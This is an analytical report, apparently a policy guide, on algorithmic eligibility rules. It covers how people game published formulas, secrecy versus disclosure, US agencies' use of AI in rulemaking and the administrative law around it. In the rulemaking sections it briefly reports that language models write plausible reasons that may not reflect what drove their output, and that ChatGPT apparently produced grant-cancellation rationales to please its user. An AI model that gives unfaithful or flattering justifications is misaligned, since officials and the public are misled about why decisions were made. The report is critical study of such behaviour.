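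The fund then publishes these weights. Half of households report honestly. The rest exaggerate until the added trouble and risk outweigh the added money, which means overstating their report by £150 times its weight. Doctoring bank statements involves ten times as much trouble and risk, so they inflate those by only £15 times the weight. If the report has a weight of 0.8, they overstate it by £120 and gain £96. The fund can cut every grant by the average gain across all households, about £48, but honest households then get £48 too little and the others £48 too much.

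Trying other weights under the same assumptions shows that an equal split is about the best the fund can do:

| Rule | Weight on report | Weight on bank statements | Typical error if nobody games | Typical error once published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past records | 0.8 | 0.2 | £27 | £55 |
| Fitted to allow for gaming | 0.5 | 0.5 | £34 | £39 |

The second rule is £16 better once it is published, although it looks £7 worse on past records. An agency that uses only past records to calculate the cost of making a rule understandable would therefore choose the wrong rule.

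### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

The fund in this example knew how hard each fact was to fake. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this difficulty in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers have learned to change their habits to qualify. The researchers could not legally lend money, so they built an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about how people used their phones and paid participants small weekly rewards.

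In some weeks the reward did not depend on phone use, which showed each person's usual behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. The researchers assumed that each additional action is more trouble than the last, so that people stop when the trouble equals the payment. This gives

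extra actions = payment per action / cost

A payment of one cent per text sent produced about 29 extra texts a week, which implies a cost of about 0.035. The same payment produced only about two extra outgoing calls, which implies a cost of 0.48. The cost for incoming calls was 1.11, since they depend on other people. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

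These costs then entered the fitting of the rule. The standard method chooses the payments that best match people's usual behaviour to what they ought to receive. The gaming-aware method chooses them to minimise the average of

[y − α − Σ βₖ × (xₖ + g × βₖ/cₖ)]²

Here y is what the person should receive, α is a fixed payment, βₖ is the payment for each instance of behaviour k, xₖ is the person's usual amount of that behaviour, cₖ is its cost, and g is the person's ease of gaming. The standard method leaves out the term g × βₖ/cₖ, which is the predicted response to the rule. Nobody knows g for a new applicant, so the program averages over the range of values found in the experiment.

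In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied whether the app used the standard or the gaming-aware rule, and whether people saw the rule. Those who saw it got the formula in words and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. Each rule used at most three facts, partly to fit on a small screen.

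The standard income rule paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The gaming-aware rule paid 0.54 cents per outgoing call and deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It also replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction of 0.12 cents per evening text, which is somewhat harder to manipulate.

The table shows the typical difference between what people received and what they should have received, averaged over all the traits the app tried to guess.

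| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Gaming-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Once disclosed, the gaming-aware rule had an error 11 per cent smaller than the standard rule's. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference for income alone was not.

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), an earlier draft revised in July 2023, gives lower figures for the harm from disclosure, shown in the middle column below. The right-hand column is calculated from the errors above, which also appear in the final version's online appendix, dated 5 August 2026 (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

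| Change | July 2023 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the standard rule | 17% | 23% |
| Disclosing the gaming-aware rule | 6% | 11% |
| Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed gaming-aware one | Less than 8% | 9.3% |

The final paper gives 9.3 per cent as the loss from disclosing the gaming-aware rule, but it calculates this from the secret standard rule's error of $3.78. It therefore updates the draft's "less than 8%", not its 6 per cent. This is the relevant figure for an agency moving from secrecy to publication, and it has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

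A check in the appendix makes all these percentages less secure. The researchers repeated the comparison without people they had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. Among the remaining people, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did no apparent harm. These estimates are imprecise, but when both rules were disclosed, the gaming-aware rule still had the smaller error, at $4.11. The evidence that allowing for gaming helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular loss in accuracy from disclosure. The researchers also favoured traits for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, so this benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

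### Cheaper ways to allow for gaming

Few agencies could run such an experiment for every rule. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the US, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30) but were still useful. In a simulation of the disclosed income rule, the error was $3.88 with the standard method, $3.64 with guessed costs and $3.59 with measured ones. Leaving the most easily changed half of the behaviours out of the rule gave $3.60. For a rule that guessed who had scored well on an intelligence test, neither shortcut made much difference.

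An official can start by listing the facts the proposed rule uses and asking what it would take to fake each one. Dropping the ones that are easiest to fake may be enough, unless they provide most of the information the rule relies on.

Publishing the standard rule and refitting it whenever people adapt is riskier. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to make gaming severe, each refitted rule looked accurate on the latest records but failed once people adapted to it. The average squared error swung between about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with 7 for the gaming-aware rule. Refitting to the records from all earlier rounds together eventually reduced the error to about 7, but only after the first two rules had failed.

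An agency can be tempted to refit even a good published rule. When a rule gives little weight to a fact, people have less reason to fake it, so the fact becomes more informative and the agency wants to increase its weight. In the hardship-fund example, refitting to records made under the equal split would raise the weight on households' reports from 0.5 to about 0.62. People would then exaggerate more, and the typical error would rise from £39 to £42. *Improving Information*, by Frankel and Kartik, analyses this temptation and shows the value of committing in advance to give less weight to data that people can fake. Publishing a rule that is hard to amend is one way to make that commitment.

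### Colombia's poverty score

Since 1994, Colombia has used a points system called Sisbén to select people for social programmes. Municipal officials interviewed households about their housing, education, income and possessions, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the eligibility formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such gap.

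Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so cheaters must usually have falsified the answers. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. They also had the same supervisor and data-entry clerk. The jump at the cutoff was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed.

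This is strong evidence that people will exploit a known formula with a sharp cutoff, but weaker evidence against telling citizens the rule. The formula went to the officials who controlled the data, and they seem to have done much of the cheating. Politics also influenced the interviews before 1997, when the formula was still secret. Many people at the time believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews before elections. In Georgia, by contrast, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households themselves manipulated a welfare score to get past a benefit threshold.

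Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a new formula in 2003 and kept the formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite research that found individuals still manipulating this second version. The national planning department (DNP 2016) reports that comparing Sisbén records with health and pension databases had exposed 384,000 suspect cases by August 2016. Such comparisons work whether or not claimants know the formula.

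The department has nevertheless kept the formula secret. When Lopez asked about the fourth version's formula for *Experimenting with Poverty* (2020), the department replied that disclosure could lead to fraud and endanger the country's "macroeconomic and financial stability". The department was also planning checks against at least 34 databases. Colombia's *Decreto 1082 de 2015* requires such tools to follow principles of transparency but exempts legally protected information. The system now sorts people into four groups, A to D. Its formula was still secret in August 2025, according to Fundación Karisma (2025), the digital-rights group that published Lopez's study.

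An agency can look for similar cheating by comparing the number of cases just above and just below each cutoff. It should first check that the formula doesn't itself produce a jump in cases there, as Camacho and Conover did by working through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers. Keeping the people who enter the data separate from those who benefit politically would address Colombia's problem more directly than hiding the formula from claimants.

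### When disclosure makes a rule more accurate

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model of hiring to show that disclosure can sometimes improve a rule's accuracy. An employer wants to hire able applicants at a fixed wage but can't observe ability. It relies on one fact that makes people more productive, such as training, and another that is only correlated with ability, such as belonging to a chess club. Anyone can fake the second fact with almost no effort, but applicants don't know which fact it is while the rule is secret.

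When the rule is secret, able applicants do little training because the chess club already sets them apart. Once the rule is published, everyone can claim to play chess, so able applicants have to train more to stand out. If training is much easier for them than for others, only they will do enough of it, and the employer can now tell the two groups apart. Its decisions become more accurate even though knowing who claims to play chess is no longer useful.

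If able applicants have only a slight advantage in training over less able ones, both groups train and the employer hires them all. Disclosure then doesn't make the employer's decisions more accurate, but the employer still gains if training raises productivity enough. Disclosure can be more attractive to the employer when the fakeable fact was a strong predictor, because able applicants then had the least reason to train. Applicants often lose, since they bear the cost of the training. In most cases where the employer prefers disclosure, the applicants prefer secrecy.

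The model's main condition is that people can improve something the decision-maker values. That may hold for a rule that rewards safe driving or contributions to a shared fund. It rarely holds for a rule that measures need, because no agency wants claimants to become poorer to qualify.

Gaming can also make a rule more accurate if the people it is meant to reach are better at gaming it. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 25 to 20 when those people found it easier than others did, and raised it to 80 when they found it harder. A benefits agency should expect the neediest claimants to find gaming harder unless it has evidence otherwise, since they often have the least time and help.

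### When an agency might withhold part of a rule

Secrecy made gaming harder in Kenya. When people saw the rule, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 39 per cent when they knew only what the app was meant to predict. But people can leak a secret rule or work it out. Björkegren and colleagues quote a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Secrecy therefore tends to favour people with inside knowledge or the patience to experiment.

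The case for withholding information is strongest in fraud detection. A tax authority publishes the rules for what people owe but not how it chooses which returns to audit. Honest taxpayers don't need that information to comply fully, and it would mainly help people who intend to cheat. Colombia could likewise publish the Sisbén formula but keep some details of its database checks secret.

This defence is much weaker for the rule that sets the tax or the benefit. An honest claimant needs that rule to plan and to notice mistakes, and withholding it penalises her for what others might do. The agency may also have a legal duty to publish it. Before claiming an exception, the agency should show that gaming would still be a serious problem after it had given less weight to easily faked facts, verified the others and made any sharp cutoff more gradual.

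If a high fraud score only prompts an official to check someone's documents, the agency can reasonably keep the formula from the public and let an independent auditor inspect it. But if a high score stops the person's payments, it determines who gets the benefit, so the case for keeping the formula secret is as weak as for any other eligibility rule.

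## Writing the reasons for a rule that an AI system proposed

An agency that has tested an AI-proposed rule still has to explain why it is adopting the rule. Saying that the optimiser found it explains where the rule came from but does not justify it. For example, the exponent of 22 in the shared-fund formula scored best with simulated players. That is a good reason to use it only if those players behaved like real people and the total they kept was the right thing to maximise, and someone at the agency has to defend both claims.

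An agency can also settle on a rule and then ask a language model for reasons. The model will write fluent reasons whether or not they influenced the choice. The economist James Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions unless their incentives change. Readers notice when a reason is missing, but they can't tell from reading a plausible reason whether it played any part in the decision.

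### What US agencies are doing

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini drafting regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported the department's plan to draft rules with AI a month later, using department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter reportedly said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

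At the demonstration, Gemini turned a topic from the audience into something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter also reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The preamble is where an agency gives its reasons for a rule, so anyone who holds that view will see little harm in automating the writing of those reasons.

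The department argues that using AI would speed up rulemaking. Complex regulations can take years, and a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. But Zerzan said, "We want good enough," and employees worried that mistakes in rules about aircraft and gas pipelines could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, which leaves fewer people to catch errors in a draft produced in 20 minutes.

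A second project aimed to remove rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under Elon Musk to cut spending and regulation, planned to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark about half for elimination, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of the housing department's regulations in under two weeks.

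The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* identifies the tool as SweetREX, named after its creator, an economics undergraduate, and says it runs mainly on Gemini. Housing officials had to treat its recommendations as correct unless they justified their disagreement in writing. This reverses the usual burden, since the agency must normally justify withdrawing a rule.

SweetREX looked for rules that imposed costs on business, limited innovation or used race-based classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). Somebody chose those criteria, and a statute may prohibit their use. The Clean Air Act, for instance, forbids the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. Nobody outside the government knows how much effect the tool has had. A source told FedScoop that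 documents released under freedom of information law do not show whether the housing department wrote or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

Agencies also use AI to sort public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, and the Transportation Department uses AI to categorise comments and detect their tone. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that former officials warn courts may overturn rules made with such help.

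One engineer's comment that points out an overlooked hazard matters more than 10,000 identical letters, because rulemaking is not a vote. She may support the rule overall, so a tool that sorts comments and records only her support will lose her objection. Officials can check for this by reading a random sample of the comments that the tool marked as unimportant. If they read 300 and find no significant objection, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the comments marked unimportant contain one. If the tool marked 100,000 comments as unimportant, almost 1,000 of them could still contain a significant objection.

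### The nearest court ruling

There appears to be no court ruling yet on a regulation that AI drafted. The closest case concerns more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million, that DOGE staff cancelled in April 2025. One staff member, Justin Fox, had entered short descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, for each one, whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an answer of under 120 characters. He copied the replies into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". ChatGPT classified a scholarly edition of ancient Roman legislation as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

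Nobody told the endowment's acting chairman, whose name was on the termination letters, that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later agreed under questioning that some of them made no sense.

In May 2026, New York federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers wholesale, with no sign that anyone had meaningfully reviewed them.

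The same reasoning should apply to a preamble, so an agency that publishes AI-written reasons could not disown them in court. But the ruling rests on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, so the court did not decide whether an agency with proper authority may rely on reasons that a language model wrote.

### The law of computer models

Agencies have used computer models to support regulations for decades, and courts have set conditions for their use. In Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld pollution limits for new coal-fired power plants. The EPA had chosen the limits partly by using a computer forecast of how electricity companies would respond. The court accepted such forecasts if the agency disclosed its assumptions and data, considered public comments, admitted uncertainty and kept responsibility for the policy decision.

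An agency must also defend its model if somebody challenges it. In 2007 the same court struck down parts of a rule that let truckers drive for up to 11 hours a day. The agency had changed its model of how fatigue affects crashes without adequately explaining the new method or letting the public comment on it.

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis apply these cases to language models and argue that an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Their argument is strong when the agency uses an output as evidence, such as a model's count of how many commenters raised a safety concern. It is weaker when a model only drafted the prose and officials can support every claim in it with other evidence, because none of the claims then depend on the model's reliability.

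When a rule comes from optimisation, the agency has to defend the simulation, because it is usually the main evidence that the rule works. The agency has to say whose behaviour the simulated people imitate and how well they predicted the behaviour of people whose data wasn't used to build the simulation.

The agency also has to defend the search that produced the rule. In the older cases, officials drew up the options and the computer predicted their effects. An optimiser also picks the option, from the range the analysts allow. If they allow only decision trees that rank tenants for grants, the search excludes paying landlords directly. The regulators in State Farm lost because they had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that never considered paying landlords could lose for the same reason, even if its program had compared a million trees.

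### How far courts should look behind the text

Ascher and Lewis wrote for a 2026 symposium on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The symposium's contributors mostly agree that an agency needs good reasons for its rule, but they disagree about how much a court should care where those reasons came from.

Ascher and Lewis argue that the Administrative Procedure Act requires people to do a substantial part of the thinking. Agencies must consider the evidence and the comments before they act, and someone who merely approves a machine's draft has arguably considered neither. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

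They also draw on a rule that disqualifies officials with an "unalterably closed mind". They suggest that an AI system prompted towards one conclusion may be incapable of changing course. This seems the weakest part of their case, because they know of no official whom a court has disqualified on this ground, and an official can start from a one-sided draft and still have an open mind. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) calls the arguments against rubber-stamping reasonable but untested.

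Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to judge a final rule by its text. If the text includes an assessment of the evidence, responses to significant comments and a coherent explanation, a judge will probably not ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the text raises suspicion. They think an agency is in a stronger position if the AI system proposes three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and officials choose one. Analysts can use distillation to offer such a choice, by presenting trees or formulas of several lengths. Officials should still check whether all the options leave out the same thing.

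Coglianese argues in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* that the main question is whether the agency can show that the tool works. If a tool does the same task thousands of times, the agency can compare its results with people's. If the tool proves better, refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

But an agency cannot validate the answer to a one-off question in this way. Coglianese asked ChatGPT about the EPA's limit on ozone, and the answer was to lower it from 70 to 60 parts per billion, with plausible reasons. The EPA sets only one national standard for each pollutant, so ChatGPT has no record of success at setting them. The agency would still have to analyse the effects of the alternatives, much as it does now.

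A hardship-fund rule falls between these cases. The city adopts it once but then uses it to decide thousands of applications, so the city can run a pilot and count evictions. That is a much more direct test of whether the rule prevents evictions than the EPA could run for a recommendation on ozone, but it cannot show that preventing evictions was the right objective.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, want courts to vary their scrutiny based on how much discretion Congress gave the agency, what the agency used AI for, and whether the rule affects people's rights or safety. Courts would apply little extra scrutiny to an agency that uses AI to find documents while carrying out a narrow instruction, but a great deal to one that asks AI to draft a rule on where to place pregnant migrant teenagers.

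Courts usually defer more to agencies with broad discretion, but Orbea and Froude want courts to scrutinise those agencies' use of AI more closely, because broad discretion leaves more value judgements that an agency might delegate to a machine. For an optimised rule, much of that judgement lies in choosing the objective. If the statute's only stated goal is to "relieve hardship", a person needs to choose between preventing evictions and helping the poorest tenants, and to state the reason.

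Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, sets the most demanding standard for the AI system itself. Its explanation should be detailed enough for someone to replicate the result and should match the steps the system actually followed. Asking a language model to reason step by step does not guarantee this. Researchers have repeatedly found that the reasoning a model writes can omit what drove its answer. Ping adds that step-by-step prompting can make fabricated claims harder to detect, because it raises the model's confidence at each stage.

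The law may not need to go that far. Courts seldom investigate what an official was thinking, but they can reject a reason that the official did not really hold. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for wanting to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said the answers would help enforce voting rights, and the Court found this explanation contrived. The Regulatory Review compares a language model's account of its own decision to such a pretext.

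The comparison fits officials who adopt a rule because an AI system recommended it and then publish the system's rationale as their own, but not officials who have studied the evidence and adopted the rule for reasons they can defend. An optimiser only searches for a higher score, so it has no reasons of its own for the agency to report. The agency has to justify the rule, but it can do that without reconstructing how the search found it.

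### When the agency does not say that it used AI

All these standards are hard to enforce if nobody knows which rules agencies used AI to help write. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues this in a forthcoming paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, and readers often can't detect it in the text, so a company or charity that wanted to challenge a rule for improper use of AI would not know which rule to challenge.

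Courts also presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Dooling thinks this presumption may have been acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she argues that AI destroys it.

The grants case illustrates her point. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none of them showed that it had used ChatGPT. This emerged only after the judge found the record incomplete and ordered the government to disclose more, which produced about 3,700 further documents. Most people who challenge a regulation have to argue from the record the agency supplies.

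Who wrote a preamble matters when it describes a choice. If a preamble says that the agency weighed safety against cost and preferred safety, but no official ever made that choice, the statement is false even if the preference is sensible. Authorship matters less for factual errors, because a judge can find them without knowing who wrote the preamble.

An executive order from the first Trump administration already requires agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI. Jones and Ünel recommend that agencies also invite comments on which model they used, who supplied it, what inputs they gave it and how they reviewed the results.

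An agency that adopts an optimised rule has less freedom to withhold its method. If its evidence comes from a simulation, the law on computer models already requires it to disclose the method. It could leave out the simulation and defend the rule on other grounds, but it would then need other evidence that the rule works.

### Checking a reason against the evidence

Officials have to check every reason given for a rule, including the ones they wrote themselves, because a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with how the rule works. This is easier when the rule is understandable, because analysts can remove one part and measure what changes.

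Suppose the eviction fund's tree includes a question about whether an applicant has children, and the draft statement gives protecting families as the reason. The analysts remove the question, refit the tree and rerun the simulation. If the number of families evicted each year rises from 40 to 52, the evidence supports the reason. If it stays at 40, the question does not protect families as claimed, and the agency has to find out what purpose it serves or drop it.

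Another quick test is to ask the language model to defend a different rule. If the fund gives priority to tenants who are 60 days behind on rent, an official can ask for a paragraph justifying 90 days. If it is as convincing as the paragraph justifying 60 days, neither paragraph is evidence for its threshold. In the grants case, McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had produced rationales simply to give the user what they seemed to want.

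Finally, the agency should confirm that the person who made the decision knew the reason at the time. A dated memorandum that she has read and signed is enough for most purposes. The agency should keep the prompts, drafts and model versions with the memorandum, because under Chenery its lawyers cannot add new reasons later.

### A model statement of reasons

The outline below continues the eviction fund example, and its details are invented. A city may not be legally required to publish everything in it, but a US federal agency would need most of it to defend a similar rule.

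| Part of the statement | Entry for the eviction fund | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and who chose it | Prevent as many evictions as possible within the budget. The city council voted to count every household equally rather than count families double. | Minutes of the vote; results under both objectives |
| Data and simulator | Records from the city's housing offices for 2022 to 2025. The simulator assumes that tenants will apply as promptly as they did in those years. | Data, code and a comparison of predictions with the pilot |
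| Limits of the search | The program could use 12 facts that tenants can document. It could not consider paying landlords directly, which officials assessed separately and rejected as more expensive. | List of facts; costing of direct payments |
| Reference policy | A neural network, the best of five methods, which would prevent 140 evictions a year. | Test results for all five methods |
| Simpler rule rejected | A tree with four leaves. On past records, it would have prevented 12 fewer evictions a year than the chosen tree. | Simulation results |
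| More complex rule rejected | A tree with 16 leaves. It would have prevented two more, but only 68 per cent of test readers could work out their own result, against 84 per cent for the chosen tree. | Simulation results and reading test |
| Price of legibility | Six evictions a year, with a 95 per cent interval from two to ten. Four of the six are of tenants under 25. | Results of the pilot |
| Known failures | The tree often misjudges tenants whose income changes from month to month. They can ask an official to review the decision. | Cases where the tree and the network disagreed |
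| Use of AI in drafting | A language model drafted the summary of comments. Two named officials checked it against the originals. | Prompts, drafts and corrections |

Analysts can easily forget the entry on the search, because they set the search limits early and may not think of them as policy. The entry on known failures is uncomfortable to write, but courts expect an agency to know the limits of its model. Officials can also use that entry to see which applications need a second look.

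The outline still has to become prose that people can read. An agency that asked a language model to explain the 60-day threshold might publish something like this:

> The city used advanced artificial intelligence to carry out a comprehensive review and identify the optimal criteria for hardship grants. The 60-day threshold reflects best practice and ensures that support reaches the most vulnerable tenants, while remaining fair, efficient and good value for money.

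The paragraph does not say what the criteria are optimal for, or whose practice is best. It would read just as well with 90 days in place of 60. The claim about the most vulnerable tenants may also be false, since the city measured evictions and not vulnerability. A better version would be longer:

> The fund gives priority to tenants who are at least 60 days behind with their rent. A computer search set the cutoff at 63 days. The city rounded it to 60, which is easier to remember and changes the estimated number of evictions prevented by less than one a year. From 2022 to 2025, landlords went to court against 31 per cent of tenants who were at least 60 days behind and 9 per cent of other tenants in arrears. The risk rises over several weeks, so a tenant who is 58 days behind faces nearly the same risk as one who is 62 days behind, but can apply again two days later. A neural network would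 have prevented about six more evictions a year, four of them among tenants under 25, but tenants could not have worked out its decisions. The city preferred a rule that most tenants can use to plan, and it will publish the number of evictions each year.

This version gives opponents something specific to dispute. A tenants' group might reply that the threshold penalises people who borrow from relatives to keep up with the rent, and produce figures on how many of them later lose their homes. The city would have to answer that comment before adopting the rule.

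## Deciding who sets the trade-off

The city in the eviction example accepts about six more evictions a year by adopting a rule that its tenants can read. Its analysts can measure that increase but cannot say whether a readable rule justifies it, so a person or an institution has to decide.

### What people choose when asked

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. A citizens' jury is a group of people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a policy question and vote. Each jury had 18 members, who received £500 for five days' work. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how they voted.

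In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between the same three kinds of system. An expert system did worse than human experts, but anyone could follow all of its reasoning. A random forest matched the experts and showed which facts affected its output, but not how. A deep-learning system did better than the experts but gave no explanation of its output.

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, most accurate |
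|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of court | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror said of the kidney scenario, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." In the last two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations partly so that people could improve their prospects. They also suspected that the data behind hiring and policing decisions were biased. The project's web page, HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, adds that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions in situations where human decisions are not usually explained.

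These votes do not show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The organisers invented the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, and a juror who prefers the unexplained system when it is far better might change her mind if it were only slightly better. The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. In the two health scenarios, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other two they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters. The groups were also small, and their votes on job applicants differed. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

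The juries voted on explanations of individual decisions and were not asked whether the general rule should be readable. Kidney matching is the scenario closest to a public rule, because it shares out something scarce. But a patient cannot change her blood group, so she could do little with a readable rule except check it for mistakes. Tenants can act on a rule about hardship grants, so that rule is more like the hiring scenario, where most jurors wanted at least a partial explanation.

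An official who surveys the public may conclude that it insists on legible rules, or that it doesn't, depending on the question asked. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. When people were asked only how important it was that an AI system be explainable, they typically rated it as more than moderately important, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. When they had to choose between explainability and accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so under those same conditions.

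The second question was also extreme. People moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. No agency faces that choice. The eviction fund, for example, is choosing between preventing 140 evictions and preventing 134. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

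Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine choosing one of three systems for an organisation. The fully transparent system was right in 75 per cent of cases, the partly transparent one in 85 per cent, and the opaque one in 95 per cent. The reported average and spread imply that about a third of participants chose each, so roughly one person in three would give up 20 percentage points of accuracy for full transparency.

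The odds of choosing a more accurate system were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring. But the context and the two other factors the researchers varied explained, together, only about 4 per cent of the variation in choices. People disagreed widely about the same decision, so an agency cannot settle the trade-off by looking up what the public wants in its field. Players in the shared-fund game preferred the simple formula to the network, but the researchers had explained only the formula to them.

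It also matters whose answers an agency counts. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* included a survey of 800 Americans, balanced between welfare claimants and non-claimants. Participants chose between AI programs that varied in how much they shortened the wait and how many more people they wrongly rejected. Among those answering for themselves, wrongful rejections influenced choices about four times as strongly as speed. The survey had no questions about explanations, but an agency that does ask about them should likewise report claimants' answers separately, because a national average mostly reflects people who will never apply to the fund.

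### Whether explanation may be traded at all

Some philosophers think a poll could not settle the question, because governments owe people explanations whatever the majority prefers. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. According to the summary in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026), this includes using a system of rules to pursue one's goals and holding people to account for mistakes and unfairness. Both are easier when people can understand the rules.

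Seth Lazar argues that citizens must be able to tell whether power over them is legitimate. This argument concerns the community as a whole, and it would count against an unexplained network even if the network prevented every eviction.

Neither argument proves that the rule itself must be simple. A government could meet much of Lazar's demand by publishing a network's objective, its test results and the vote that approved it. Buijsman points out that such transparency lets people object to the system as a whole but does little to help someone challenge a single decision. Vredenburgh's argument comes closer to requiring readable rules, since people can hardly navigate a system of rules they cannot read. Even so, an online calculator might give a claimant much of what she needs to plan.

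The main reply is that people harmed by a worse rule also have a claim. The bioethicist Alex John London argues that insisting on explainable medical systems can leave patients with undiagnosed diseases if those systems are less accurate. In the eviction example, the claim belongs to the six households that lose their homes each year because the city chose the tree. Their claim is easy to overlook because they will rarely learn that another rule would have kept them in their homes, whereas a tenant who cannot understand a refusal knows she has a complaint.

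London also observes that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. That comparison is weaker for public rules, because a legislator can read what a tax requires even if she doesn't know what effect it will have.

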